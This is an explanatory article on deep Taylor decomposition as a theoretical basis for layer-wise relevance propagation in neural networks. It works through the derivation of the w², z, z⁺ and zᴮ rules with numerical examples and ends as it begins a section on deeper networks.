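# Deep Taylor decomposition as a theoretical basis for relevance propagation rules

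## What is deep Taylor decomposition meant to justify?

Deep Taylor decomposition is a mathematical framework in explainable machine learning for explaining which parts of an input led a trained neural network to a particular output. Montavon, Bach and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), and a journal version followed in 2017. It is meant to give a theoretical basis to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that passes a score backward through a network, from the output to the inputs, by a fixed rule at each layer. The inventors of LRP had chosen their rules largely on heuristic grounds. Deep Taylor decomposition derives rules of the same kind from the first-order Taylor expansion, a standard tool of calculus.

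### Relevance maps and propagation rules

The networks in question consist of layers of neurons. A neuron j takes numbers x₁, x₂, … from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

xⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. An image classifier stacks many such layers. VGG-16, which appears in much of this literature, has 16 of them and 138 million weights. Its input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The value of one neuron at the top, f(x), measures the evidence that the image x belongs to a given class.

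A relevance map assigns each input a number R, its share of the output f(x). For images, researchers usually draw the map as a heatmap over the pixels. If the network classifies a photograph as "rooster", most of the relevance might fall on the comb and head.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, published LRP in July of that year. The procedure starts at the top, where the output neuron has relevance f(x). Each neuron's relevance then goes to the neurons that feed it, in shares, and a neuron in the lower layer adds up the shares that arrive from above. The formula for the shares is the propagation rule, and in its simplest form it reads

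Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₕ qₕⱼ) Rⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is some measure of how much neuron i contributed to neuron j, and h runs over all the neurons that feed j. The fractions for each j sum to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit: current obeys a conservation law at every node, and therefore the current that enters at one end equals the sum of what leaves at the others.

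Rules differ in how they define q. The obvious choice is input times weight, xᵢwᵢⱼ, which gives the z-rule (also called LRP-0). For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias has contributions of 6 and −2 and an output of 4. If its relevance is also 4, the z-rule passes 6 to the first input and −2 to the second. The rule can produce very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 6 and −5.9, the output is only 0.1, and the inputs receive 60 and −59 times the neuron's relevance.

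Bach and colleagues offered two remedies. Their ε-rule enlarges the denominator by a constant ε. With ε = 4, the example neuron passes on 3 and −1, and the other half of its relevance disappears. Their αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by two factors, α and β, which sum to one. With α = 2 and β = −1 the example neuron passes on 8 and −4; with α = 1 and β = 0 it passes on 4 and 0. (Later papers reverse the sign of β, so that the setting 2 and −1 appears there as α = 2, β = 1.)

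The method did not fix these constants. For an existing image network, Bach and colleagues printed maps with ε = 0.01, with ε = 100, and with α = 2 and β = −1. The small ε gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, while the large ε gave coarser maps with less negative relevance. They had defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than as the solution to an optimisation problem, and they left the choice of rule to the user. They also listed among their open questions whether shares proportional to weighted activations "can be analytically justified". Five of the same six authors answered with deep Taylor decomposition that December.

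### Conservation and positivity

A natural way to justify a rule is to state what a good relevance map must satisfy and show that the rule produces such maps. Montavon and colleagues set two such requirements for a function f that is never negative. A map is conservative if the relevances of all pixels sum to the output, Σₚ Rₚ = f(x), and positive if no pixel has negative relevance. They call a map with both properties consistent. When f(x) = 0, a consistent map must assign zero relevance to every pixel, because non-negative numbers sum to zero only if all of them are zero. A map that is only conservative could have large positive and negative relevances that cancel.

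Conservation makes each relevance score a portion of a known total. Positivity is easier to dispute. As the 2015 paper acknowledges, it requires assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence, so no pixel can count against the class. Yet Bach and colleagues had treated negative relevance as informative. In their tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the open top of a "4" showed up as evidence against reading it as a "9", which a map with only positive values cannot show. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later chapter by Samek, Arras and colleagues from the same research group, lists a meaningful sign among the properties that an explanation should have.

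Even if one grants both requirements, they do little to determine which map to use. Montavon and colleagues show this with two examples. One map assigns f(x)/d to each of the d pixels, and another assigns all of f(x) to the first pixel. Both maps meet the requirements, yet neither uses anything about the network except its final output. They conclude that nobody can in practice write down every property that makes a map meaningful, and that the choice of algorithm, for example one derived from a mathematical model, has to supply the rest implicitly.

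Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, contrast the method with Shapley values, which divide a joint payoff among players in game theory. Four axioms uniquely determine the Shapley values, but deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable set of axioms. Its justification therefore depends mostly on the derivation. If the method does select a rule, it must do so through the Taylor expansion and the point around which one expands.

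### The Taylor expansion and its root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and its slopes at some reference point x̃. For a function of two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x̃) + ∂f/∂x₁ · (x₁ − x̃₁) + ∂f/∂x₂ · (x₂ − x̃₂) + residual

with both derivatives taken at x̃. The value f(x̃) is the zero-order term. The two products in the middle are the first-order terms, and Taylor decomposition takes these as the relevances R₁ and R₂: an input is relevant if it differs from the reference and if the function responds to it. The residual collects everything that comes from curvature. Most of its terms involve several inputs at once, so there is no straightforward way to credit them to one input or another.

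The product f = x₁x₂ illustrates these parts. At the input (3, 2) its value is 6. Expanding around (1, 1) gives a zero-order term of 1, relevances of 2 and 1, and a residual of 2, so the relevances account for only half of the output. Expanding around a root point, where the function is zero, removes the zero-order term, but the product has many such points. The root (3, 0) assigns all 6 to x₂, while (0, 2) assigns all 6 to x₁. At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, so the entire output ends up in the residual. These explanations of the same output differ only because of the choice of root.

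Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root point with a picture of a building. The ideal root point is the same picture with the building blurred out and the trees and sky unchanged. The two images then differ only at the building, so the relevance falls there. Mathematically, they propose the nearest root, which is the point ξ in the input domain that minimises the squared distance ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0.

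An expansion point close to x does not help unless it is also a root. Sensitivity analysis, an older technique that scores each input by its squared derivative, corresponds to an expansion around a point infinitesimally close to x in the direction of steepest descent. The function has hardly changed at that point, so the zero-order term accounts for almost all of the output. The scores therefore describe what would make the image slightly more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car.

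The method has a forerunner in labour economics. In 1973 Oaxaca published a way to split the gap in average (log) earnings between two groups, which *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models* (Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou, 2016) sets out in detail. Suppose men average 14 years of schooling with a return of 0.10 a year, and women 12 years with a return of 0.08. The fitted gap is 1.40 − 0.96 = 0.44. The difference in schooling explains 0.10 × (14 − 12) = 0.20 of this, and economists examine the unexplained 0.24 for discrimination. The explained part is a slope times a distance from a reference, the same form as a first-order Taylor term. *The Taylor Decomposition* (Bazen and Joutard, 2013) made this link explicit and extended the method to nonlinear models, and Montavon and colleagues cite it as a theoretical foundation.

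The economists had also run into difficulties that reappear with neural networks. Bazen and Joutard report that decomposing a nonlinear model always leaves a remainder, unless one adopts "an ad hoc or tautological basis" for the decomposition. The result also depends on the reference group. Evaluating the schooling gap at the women's rate of return lowers the explained part of the example from 0.20 to 0.16 and raises the unexplained part to 0.28, and no general principle makes either measure the correct one.

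### Why one expansion of the whole network fails

One can apply the same decomposition directly to a deep network, treating f as a single function of the pixels. Finding the nearest root then takes a lot of computation, because the search is iterative and each step requires the network's output and gradient. The problem may also be non-convex, so the search can settle on a point that is only locally best or fail to reach a solution at all.

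The search may find a root that is useless. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, note that an image for VGG-16 has 50,176 pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. The result is an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original to a person but gets a very different score from the network. It explains nothing as a root point, because the difference x − x̃ has no visible content. Bach and colleagues had considered looking for the root on a straight line from the image to its nearest neighbour in another class, but for natural images, most points on such a line don't look like real images.

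Taylor decomposition can also lose relevance. For a smooth function, the gradient at the nearest root x̃ points in the same direction as x − x̃, so every relevance is non-negative, but the map is generally not conservative because of the residual. Montavon and colleagues measured this on a network with a single hidden layer of 400 neurons. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to output 100 if one of them was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. They used the nearest point at which the output fell below a tenth of its original value as an approximate root. The resulting maps were mostly positive but lost a large fraction of the relevance. The zero-order term was less than a tenth of the output, so most of this loss must have come from the residual, even though the network was far shallower than those in practical use.

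A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, which are connected sets of inputs on which the gradient is constant. Within a region, the first-order expansion is exact and leaves no residual. Sixt and Landgraf therefore require the root point to lie in the same linear region as the input. Otherwise, the gradient at the root may have little to do with the gradient at the input, and the error has no bound. They add that the number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the network in the worst case, which leaves only a small neighbourhood around the input for a valid root. The network's output must also be zero at the root, and in a deep network the input's region may contain no such point.

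For one class of networks there is a way out. If a ReLU network has no biases, then scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. Montavon, Samek and Müller use this to place the root on the line from the input to the origin, infinitesimally close to the origin. It lies in the input's own linear region, the residual vanishes, and the relevances become

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

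This is gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it. Here it conserves the output exactly and needs only one backward pass, so whole-network Taylor decomposition is sometimes tractable. The objection to gradient × input is that its maps are poor. According to Samek, Arras and colleagues, a root near the origin is usually so far from the actual image that it introduces spurious negative relevance.

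Its other weakness is that in deep networks the gradient can vary from one input to the next almost like white noise, an effect known as shattered gradients. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output did. The function max(x₁, x₂), for positive inputs, shows how this can happen. At (3, 2), gradient × input assigns 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. At (2, 3), the assignment is reversed. It switches abruptly on the line x₁ = x₂, although the function is continuous there. Samek and colleagues add that a deep network's prediction mixes the effects of neurons that respond to very few inputs with those of neurons that respond to many, and that no single linear expansion can capture both.

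### One expansion per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this one hard problem with many easy ones. Instead of expanding f around a single root image, it treats the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron as a function of the activations in the layer below, and expands that function around a root point x̃⁽ʲ⁾ chosen for that neuron alone. The first-order terms are the shares that go to the lower neurons:

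Rᵢ = Σⱼ ∂Rⱼ/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)

with each derivative taken at the neuron's own root point. The same step then repeats one layer further down until it reaches the pixels. If every local expansion is conservative, so is the whole map, and the same holds for positivity.

The local problem is easy because a single ReLU neuron has only two linear pieces, one where it is active and one where it outputs zero. The example neuron, max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂), reaches zero along the line 3x₁ = 2x₂, where points are easy to find with algebra. An expansion from the active side of that line has no residual. This argument applies when a neuron's relevance equals its output. Further down in a deep network, a neuron's relevance also depends on everything above it, so the argument needs a simplified approximation of the true relevance function.

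Montavon and colleagues present deep Taylor decomposition as reconciling two views of a network: as a mathematical function to expand, and as a graph along which messages travel. They compare it to backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, which can also be viewed both ways. Their main finding is that the local expansions yield rules similar to the αβ-rule and the ε-rule, with particular values for parameters that were "previously set heuristically". Later writing by the group is more confident. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) write that deep Taylor decomposition can theoretically justify the propagation procedure, and Samek, Arras and colleagues write that in its light the rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined". Sixt and Landgraf disagree, arguing that the theory is under-constrained and can be made to support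 virtually any explanation if root points are allowed to vary with the input.

The disagreement is about what a derivation must do to count as a justification. A principled derivation would start from premises that someone could accept without seeing any heatmaps, such as the range of values a layer's inputs can take or a requirement that the root stay close to the data. Those premises would have to hold in the networks where people actually use the rule. They would also have to exclude some rules, perhaps including one that practitioners like.

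To justify a rule post hoc, one works in the opposite direction, starting with a rule already in use, searching for a root point that reproduces it, and treating the discovery of one as support. Such a search has many ways to succeed. In the case of the example neuron, the line 3x₁ = 2x₂ contains infinitely many points, each of which splits the relevance differently, and all the splits sum to 4. A theory developed after a rule can still give a good reason for it, provided that the theory's premises could have led to a different rule.

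## How does the choice of a root point produce a propagation rule?

Montavon and colleagues derive their rules on a network small enough to solve by hand, with one layer of ReLU neurons and an output that sums them. The relevance of every neuron is then a known function of the inputs, so each Taylor expansion is exact. Each rule is derived for a different input domain, the set of values that the inputs can take. For each domain, they choose a direction to move from the actual input and expand the neuron's relevance around the point along that direction where its output reaches zero.

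### The pooling step

The network first detects features and then pools them. Each detection neuron j computes a pre-activation, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The output neuron k adds up the detection neurons' outputs, xₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ.

Suppose a network has three inputs with the values (2, 1, 1) and two detection neurons. Neuron A has weights (2, −1, 1) and a bias of −1. Its pre-activation is 4 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, so it outputs 3. Neuron B has weights (0, 1, 1) and the same bias, and it outputs 1. The network's output is therefore 3 + 1 = 4.

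Both biases are negative because the derivation requires bⱼ ≤ 0 for every neuron. If all the inputs are zero, each pre-activation equals the neuron's bias, so the network outputs zero and has a root. Positive biases would remove this guarantee. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and 1 and a bias of 1 outputs at least 1 for all non-negative inputs. Large image classifiers do have positive biases, and Montavon and colleagues treat each positive bias as an extra neuron. This neuron takes a share of the relevance, so less reaches the pixels.

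The backward pass starts with the output, Rₖ = xₖ, which is 4 in the example. As a function of the detection neurons, this relevance is simply their sum:

Rₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ

The sum is zero wherever the outputs of A and B cancel, for instance at (1, −1) or (−2, 2). But a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number, and non-negative numbers add up to zero only if each of them is zero. The only admissible root is (0, 0). The slope of the sum is 1 in every direction, so the first-order term for neuron j is 1 · (xⱼ − 0), and

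Rⱼ = xⱼ

Neuron A receives 3 and neuron B receives 1.

Without the restriction to non-negative outputs, one could choose the root nearest to (3, 1), which is (1, −1), and both neurons would receive a relevance of 2, although A is three times as active as B. The restriction leaves only one root, so the rule follows from the fact that ReLU neurons never output negative values, which one can accept without having seen a heatmap.

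A second argument, which doesn't use the Taylor expansion, also supports the pooling rule. In the journal version of the paper, Montavon et al. (2017) describe a "natural decomposition" for functions that are sums of non-negative terms, each depending on a single variable. Each variable's relevance is its own term, which is also how much the output would fall if that variable were switched off. The pooling sum has this form, so the natural decomposition gives the same split as the Taylor expansion. For example, switching off neuron A would lower the output from 4 to 1, so its relevance is 3.

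### From a search direction to a formula

Since Rⱼ = xⱼ, the relevance of a detection neuron is an explicit function of the inputs:

Rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

If the neuron is inactive, the actual input is already a root. The difference between input and root is zero, and the neuron passes nothing on. If the neuron is active, one needs a point where its pre-activation is zero. For neuron A these points form a plane, 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ = 1, and any point on it would do. To select one, choose a search direction v and move along it from the actual input x by some amount t:

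x̃ = x + t·v

This changes the pre-activation from Rⱼ to Rⱼ + t · Σₘ vₘwₘⱼ, where m runs over all the inputs. It reaches zero at t = −Rⱼ / Σₘ vₘwₘⱼ. The difference between the actual input and the root is therefore

xᵢ − x̃ᵢ = vᵢ · Rⱼ / Σₘ vₘwₘⱼ

The slope of an active neuron with respect to input i is wᵢⱼ. Multiplying the difference by this slope gives the first-order term, and adding up the terms from all the detection neurons gives the general formula:

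Rᵢ = Σⱼ (vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₘ vₘwₘⱼ) Rⱼ

Each detection neuron has its own search direction v and its own root, so there is generally no single reference input for the whole network. The length and sign of v cancel in the formula. The fractions for each neuron add up to one, so the formula conserves relevance whatever the direction. Sixt and Landgraf point out that almost any direction works, except one perpendicular to the weights, which runs parallel to the plane and never meets it.

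A ReLU has a kink where its pre-activation is zero, with slope wᵢⱼ on the active side and 0 on the other. The derivation uses the active-side slope. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, put this slightly differently and place the root inside the active region, at a point "with near-zero output". Points beyond the plane also have zero output, but they are useless for an expansion because their slopes are all zero. The origin is such a point for neuron A, whose pre-activation there is −1. Expanding there would assign nothing to any input and leave the entire output in the residual.

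Sixt and Landgraf observe that Taylor's theorem would also allow any point on the active side, since the neuron is linear there. But such a point is not a root, so part of the relevance would stay in the zero-order term.

The supplement to the 2015 paper gives a procedure for this. For each active neuron, the first step is to define a line or segment that starts at the actual input. The second is to check that it stays inside the input domain and contains a root. The third is to insert its direction into the general formula. The resulting rule does not contain the root, so applying it does not require computing the root. All the rules reduce to a few matrix multiplications per layer.

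Bach and colleagues had also considered searching for the root along a line from the image to another data point. Otherwise, they required only that the root be not too far from the image, and left further details for later. Deep Taylor decomposition specifies a root for each neuron, and constructs the second point on the line from the weights and the domain instead of taking it from data.

The sign of an input's share is also easy to interpret, because the share is the input's weight times the difference between its actual value and its value at the root. The share is positive if an input with a positive weight has a lower value at the root, or if an input with a negative weight, which inhibits the neuron, has a higher value there. The choice of direction therefore determines whether an inhibiting input receives positive, negative or zero relevance.

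### Unrestricted inputs: the w²-rule

If the inputs can be any real numbers, every point on the plane is admissible, and it is natural to choose the nearest one. The shortest path to a plane is perpendicular to it, and this is the direction of the weights. Setting vᵢ = wᵢⱼ gives the w²-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ² / Σₘ wₘⱼ²) Rⱼ

For neuron A, the squared weights are 4, 1 and 1, so the inputs receive 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 of the relevance of 3, or (2, 0.5, 0.5). The root is (1, 1.5, 0.5), where the pre-activation is 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

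The fractions depend only on the weights, so the input affects the explanation only through Rⱼ, or how active each detection neuron is. In their 2016 paper, Montavon and colleagues describe the rule as the product of sensitivity (the squared slope, up to a normalising constant) and saliency (the neuron's activation). The 2015 paper compares the rule to older measures of input-variable importance, which used absolute weights instead of squared ones. Because of the factor Rⱼ, the w²-rule gives a separate explanation for each data point.

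An input of zero can therefore receive relevance. If the second input of neuron A falls from 1 to 0, the output rises to 4 and that input's share rises to 0.67. This is reasonable for a quantity such as temperature in degrees Celsius, where zero is a value like any other, but less reasonable if zero means that a feature is absent.

### When the nearest root leaves the domain

In a network's hidden layers, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other ReLU neurons, so they cannot be negative. The w²-rule uses the nearest root, which can have negative coordinates. If neuron A receives the inputs (2, 1, 0.2) and outputs 2.2, for example, its nearest root is approximately (1.27, 1.37, −0.17). No ReLU neuron can output −0.17, so the explanation would compare the layer's actual state with an impossible one.

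One could instead look for the nearest root among the non-negative points. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged this option in 2016, but it would require solving an optimisation problem for each neuron. They chose a fixed direction that is "not necessarily optimal" but is certain to lead to a root within the domain. From this step, the derivation depends on convenience as well as on the domain. The rule for unrestricted inputs uses the nearest root overall, whereas the rules for restricted inputs use the nearest root on a segment that has already been chosen.

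The remaining rules all use a line segment from the input x to a point e in the domain where the neuron's pre-activation is zero or negative. If the domain only limits how low or high each coordinate can be, it contains the whole segment, because each coordinate on the segment lies between its values at x and e. The pre-activation is positive at x but not at e, and it changes at a constant rate between them, so it must reach zero somewhere on the segment.

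The search direction is v = x − e, where e is the far end of the search segment that starts at x. The root lies a fraction Rⱼ / Σₘ vₘwₘⱼ of the way from x to e, and this fraction is never more than one. Choosing e is enough to derive a rule.

### The z-rule and gradient × input

The simplest far end is the origin. The neuron's pre-activation there equals its bias, which is zero or negative by assumption. The segment from x to the origin also stays within all the domains that Montavon and colleagues consider. With vᵢ = xᵢ, the general formula becomes the z-rule:

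Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₘ xₘwₘⱼ) Rⱼ

For neuron A, the contributions xᵢwᵢⱼ are 4, −1 and 1, which sum to 4. The relevance to distribute is 3, so the rule multiplies each contribution by 3/4 to give (3, −0.75, 0.75). The root is three quarters of the way to the origin, at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

The z-rule can inflate relevance when contributions nearly cancel, but not in the one-layer network. The contributions to an active neuron add up to its output minus its bias. Since the bias is not positive, this sum is at least as large as the relevance the neuron has to distribute. The rule therefore multiplies each contribution by at most one, so no input receives more relevance, in absolute value, than it contributed. Inflation requires either a positive bias or a relevance that is large compared with the neuron's activation, as can occur in deeper networks.

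The z-rule is closely related to gradient × input. Neuron A has gradient (2, −1, 1), and multiplying it by the inputs gives relevances of (4, −1, 1). These add up to 4, but the neuron outputs 3 because the bias contributes −1. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) states that the output of any ReLU network equals gradient × input plus a set of bias terms, obtained by treating each bias as an additional input.

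The z-rule gives (3, −0.75, 0.75) and gradient × input gives (4, −1, 1) because the methods move different distances from the input. Gradient × input extends the active, sloping part of the function all the way to the origin, where it would equal −1, although the ReLU prevents the actual neuron's output from falling below zero. The z-rule stops where the output reaches zero, so it distributes exactly 3.

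Many authors nevertheless treat the two methods as equivalent, which they are under a different convention for the bias. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, prove that LRP reduces to gradient × input if the denominators include the bias. The denominator for neuron A is then 4 − 1 = 3, which is the neuron's output, so it cancels the relevance of 3 and leaves only the contributions. In a deeper network with ReLU neurons, each denominator cancels against a numerator from the layer above, leaving only the input times the gradient.

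Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, obtain the same result by treating the bias as an input neuron with a constant value of 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a version for other activation functions. In that version, the rule equals the input times a modified gradient, which replaces the slope of the activation function with the ratio of a neuron's output to its pre-activation. For an active ReLU neuron, the slope and the ratio are both 1.

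Leaving the bias out of the denominator rescales contributions by a factor that differs between neurons, so it changes more than the overall scale of the map. The factor is 3/4 for A but 1/2 for B, whose contributions (0, 1, 1) add up to 2 while its output is 1. For the whole example network, gradient × input assigns (4, 0, 2) to the inputs and −2 to the two biases, while the z-rule assigns (3, −0.25, 1.25) to the inputs. The second input therefore has negative relevance under the z-rule but none under gradient × input.

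The biases can matter a good deal in practice. *Full-Gradient Representation* also counts implicit biases, such as the running averages in batch normalisation layers, and reports that these are often much larger than the explicit bias parameters in practical networks.

### Non-negative inputs: the z⁺-rule

For non-negative inputs, the z-rule satisfies the domain restriction, since the segment from the input to the origin contains no negative values, but it fails the positivity requirement. Neuron A's second input receives −0.75 because it inhibits the neuron, so moving it towards zero would by itself raise the neuron's output.

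The remedy is to lower only the inputs that excite the neuron and to leave the inhibiting ones where they are. The far end of the segment then has the value 0 wherever the weight is positive and keeps the actual value xᵢ wherever the weight is negative. For neuron A this is the point (0, 1, 0), with a pre-activation of −1 − 1 = −2. In general, let wᵢⱼ⁺ be the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and let wᵢⱼ⁻ be the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The pre-activation at the far end is

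Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ⁻ + bⱼ

Every term in it is zero or negative because the inputs are non-negative, so the neuron's output there is zero. The segment also stays in the domain, since all the coordinates of both ends are non-negative.

The search direction is vᵢ = xᵢ where the weight is positive and vᵢ = 0 elsewhere. The result is the z⁺-rule, which for non-negative inputs is the same as LRP-α1β0:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₘ xₘwₘⱼ⁺) Rⱼ

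The positive contributions to neuron A are 4 and 1, so its inputs receive 4/5, 0 and 1/5 of the relevance, or (2.4, 0, 0.6). The root point is (0.8, 1, 0.4). For the inputs (2, 1, 0.2), where the w²-rule's root point fell outside the domain, the z⁺-rule's root point is approximately (0.95, 1, 0.10), which has no negative values.

The inhibiting input still affects the calculation by reducing the relevance of the other inputs. If neuron A's second input, the inhibiting one, were 0 instead of 1, the neuron would output 4, and its other two inputs would receive relevance of 3.2 and 0.8. The map does not show which input caused the reduction.

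The non-negative domain only partly justifies the z⁺-rule. It excludes the w²-rule as a general method, but excluding the z-rule requires the positivity condition. The z⁺ root is also not the closest admissible one. For the input (2, 1, 0.2), the nearest non-negative root is (1.2, 1.4, 0), which would give the inhibiting input a relevance of 0.4 instead of zero.

### Bounded inputs: the zᴮ-rule

Pixels have a lowest possible value lᵢ and a highest possible value hᵢ, with lᵢ ≤ 0 ≤ hᵢ. The bounded-input rule, or zᴮ-rule, moves each input towards the bound that lowers the neuron's activation, so the segment ends at lᵢ where the weight is positive and at hᵢ where the weight is negative.

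If neuron A's inputs lie between −1 and 3, the far end is (−1, 3, −1). The pre-activation there is −2 − 3 − 1 − 1 = −7. In general it is

Σᵢ (lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ + hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) + bⱼ

Each product combines one factor that is zero or positive with one that is zero or negative, so no term can be positive and the neuron's output is zero. The far end consists of permitted values, and the actual input does too, so every point between them lies within the bounds. (If a weight is exactly zero, the formula puts that coordinate at 0, which is also a permitted value, and the input receives no relevance in any case.)

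The search direction is vᵢ = xᵢ − lᵢ where the weight is positive and vᵢ = xᵢ − hᵢ where it is negative. Inserting it into the general formula gives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₘ qₘⱼ) Rⱼ, with qᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

For neuron A, v is (3, −2, 2), and multiplying by the weights gives q = (6, 2, 2). The shares are (1.8, 0.6, 0.6), and the root is three tenths of the way along the segment, at (1.1, 1.6, 0.4).

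The condition lᵢ ≤ 0 ≤ hᵢ requires pixel values to be coded so that their range includes zero. If the pixels ran from 0.2 to 1, a neuron with positive weights and no bias would be active for every possible image and would have no root in the domain. In their experiments with handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues met the condition by coding black as −0.5 and white as 1.5.

Compared with the z-rule, the zᴮ-rule has extra terms in its denominator that depend on the bounds and the weights but not on the image. Montavon and colleagues note a similarity to the ε-rule, which also adds a term to the denominator. Bach and colleagues added ε to keep the denominator away from zero, whereas the zᴮ-rule includes the bounds to make every share non-negative. The bounds also appear in the numerator, so the shares still add up to the full relevance.

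### Conservation and positivity

Montavon and colleagues prove that the w²-, z⁺- and zᴮ-rules are consistent, meaning both conservative and positive, for every one-layer network with non-positive biases. The z⁺-rule also requires non-negative inputs, and the zᴮ-rule requires inputs within the rule's bounds.

Conservation follows from the general formula as long as no active neuron has a denominator of zero:

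Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ xⱼ = f(x)

A rule cannot redistribute a neuron's relevance if the rule's denominator is zero, but this happens only when the neuron is inactive. For the w²-rule, the denominator is zero only if all the weights are zero. The pre-activation then equals the bias, which is not positive, so the neuron is inactive. For the z⁺- and zᴮ-rules, the 2015 supplement shows that if the denominator is zero, no input contributes positively to the neuron, so it is also inactive.

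The segment construction explains why, because the denominator Σₘ vₘwₘⱼ is the amount by which the pre-activation falls between the actual input and the far end of the segment. An active neuron starts above zero and ends at or below zero, so this amount must be positive. For neuron A, the pre-activation falls from 3 to −2 under the z⁺-rule and from 3 to −7 under the zᴮ-rule, which gives the denominators of 5 and 10. The same argument applies to the z-rule, which is also conservative and has a denominator of 3 − (−1) = 4.

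To prove positivity, one checks that no numerator is negative. The w²-rule has squares in its numerators. The z⁺-rule has products of a non-negative input and a non-negative weight. For the zᴮ-rule, the numerator splits into two parts:

qᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢⱼ⁺ + (xᵢ − hᵢ)wᵢⱼ⁻

Neither part can be negative. Both factors in the first part are zero or positive because xᵢ is at least lᵢ, and both factors in the second are zero or negative because xᵢ is at most hᵢ.

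These proofs show that positivity depends on the search direction. A share is negative exactly when vᵢ and wᵢⱼ have opposite signs, as they do for neuron A's second input under the z-rule. With the other three directions, they never do. This is a good reason to prefer those directions if one already wants maps without negative relevance, but it is not a reason to want such maps.

### One inhibiting input, four answers

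The four rules divide the same output of 3 among the same inputs (2, 1, 1) as follows:

| Rule | Search direction v | Root point | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (2, −1, 1) | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
| z | (2, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (3, −0.75, 0.75) |
| z⁺ | (2, 0, 1) | (0.8, 1, 0.4) | (2.4, 0, 0.6) |
| zᴮ, from −1 to 3 | (3, −2, 2) | (1.1, 1.6, 0.4) | (1.8, 0.6, 0.6) |

All four rules assign the most relevance to the first input. They differ on the second, which has a weight of −1 and lowers the neuron's output by 1. The w²-rule assigns it 0.5, the z-rule −0.75, the z⁺-rule 0 and the zᴮ-rule 0.6. Depending on the rule, the same pixel could appear on a heatmap as evidence for the class, evidence against it or irrelevant.

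Each answer is correct relative to its own root. Under the z-rule, the reference value of the second input is 0.25. The actual value of 1 inhibits the neuron more than that, so the input receives a negative score. Under the zᴮ-rule, the reference value is 1.6. The actual value inhibits the neuron less than that, so the input receives a positive score for not being higher. A positive score from the w²-rule or the zᴮ-rule therefore does not show that an input excites the neuron. Accuracy does not distinguish the four expansions, because all of them are exact and each set of shares adds up to 3.

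The rules agree for neuron B. It has no negative weights, and its two active connections have equal weights and equal inputs, so every rule gives the shares (0, 0.5, 0.5).

The rules assume different input domains, but this only partly explains why their shares for neuron A differ. If it were the whole explanation, the zᴮ-rule should approach the w²-rule as the bounds widen to include all real numbers. But with bounds of −c and c, the zᴮ-rule's shares for neuron A approach (1.5, 0.75, 0.75) as c grows without limit. These shares are proportional to the absolute weights, whereas the w²-rule's shares, (2, 0.5, 0.5), are proportional to the squared weights.

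The contrast is sharper for non-negative inputs. With a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 100, the zᴮ-rule assigns about 2.86 of the 3 units to the inhibiting input, because the segment used to find the root point ends where that input equals 100. This share approaches 3 as the upper bound grows. If there is no upper bound, the recommended rule is the z⁺-rule, which leaves the inhibiting input at its actual value and so assigns it no relevance.

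## What has to be assumed to go beyond one layer?

In the one-layer network, every neuron's relevance is a known function of the inputs, because it equals the neuron's activation. In a deeper network this is true only at the top. A neuron further down receives shares of relevance from several neurons above it, and these shares depend on its neighbours' activations and on all the higher layers. The backward pass gives the neuron's relevance for the actual input, but a Taylor expansion also needs the slopes and a point where the relevance is zero.

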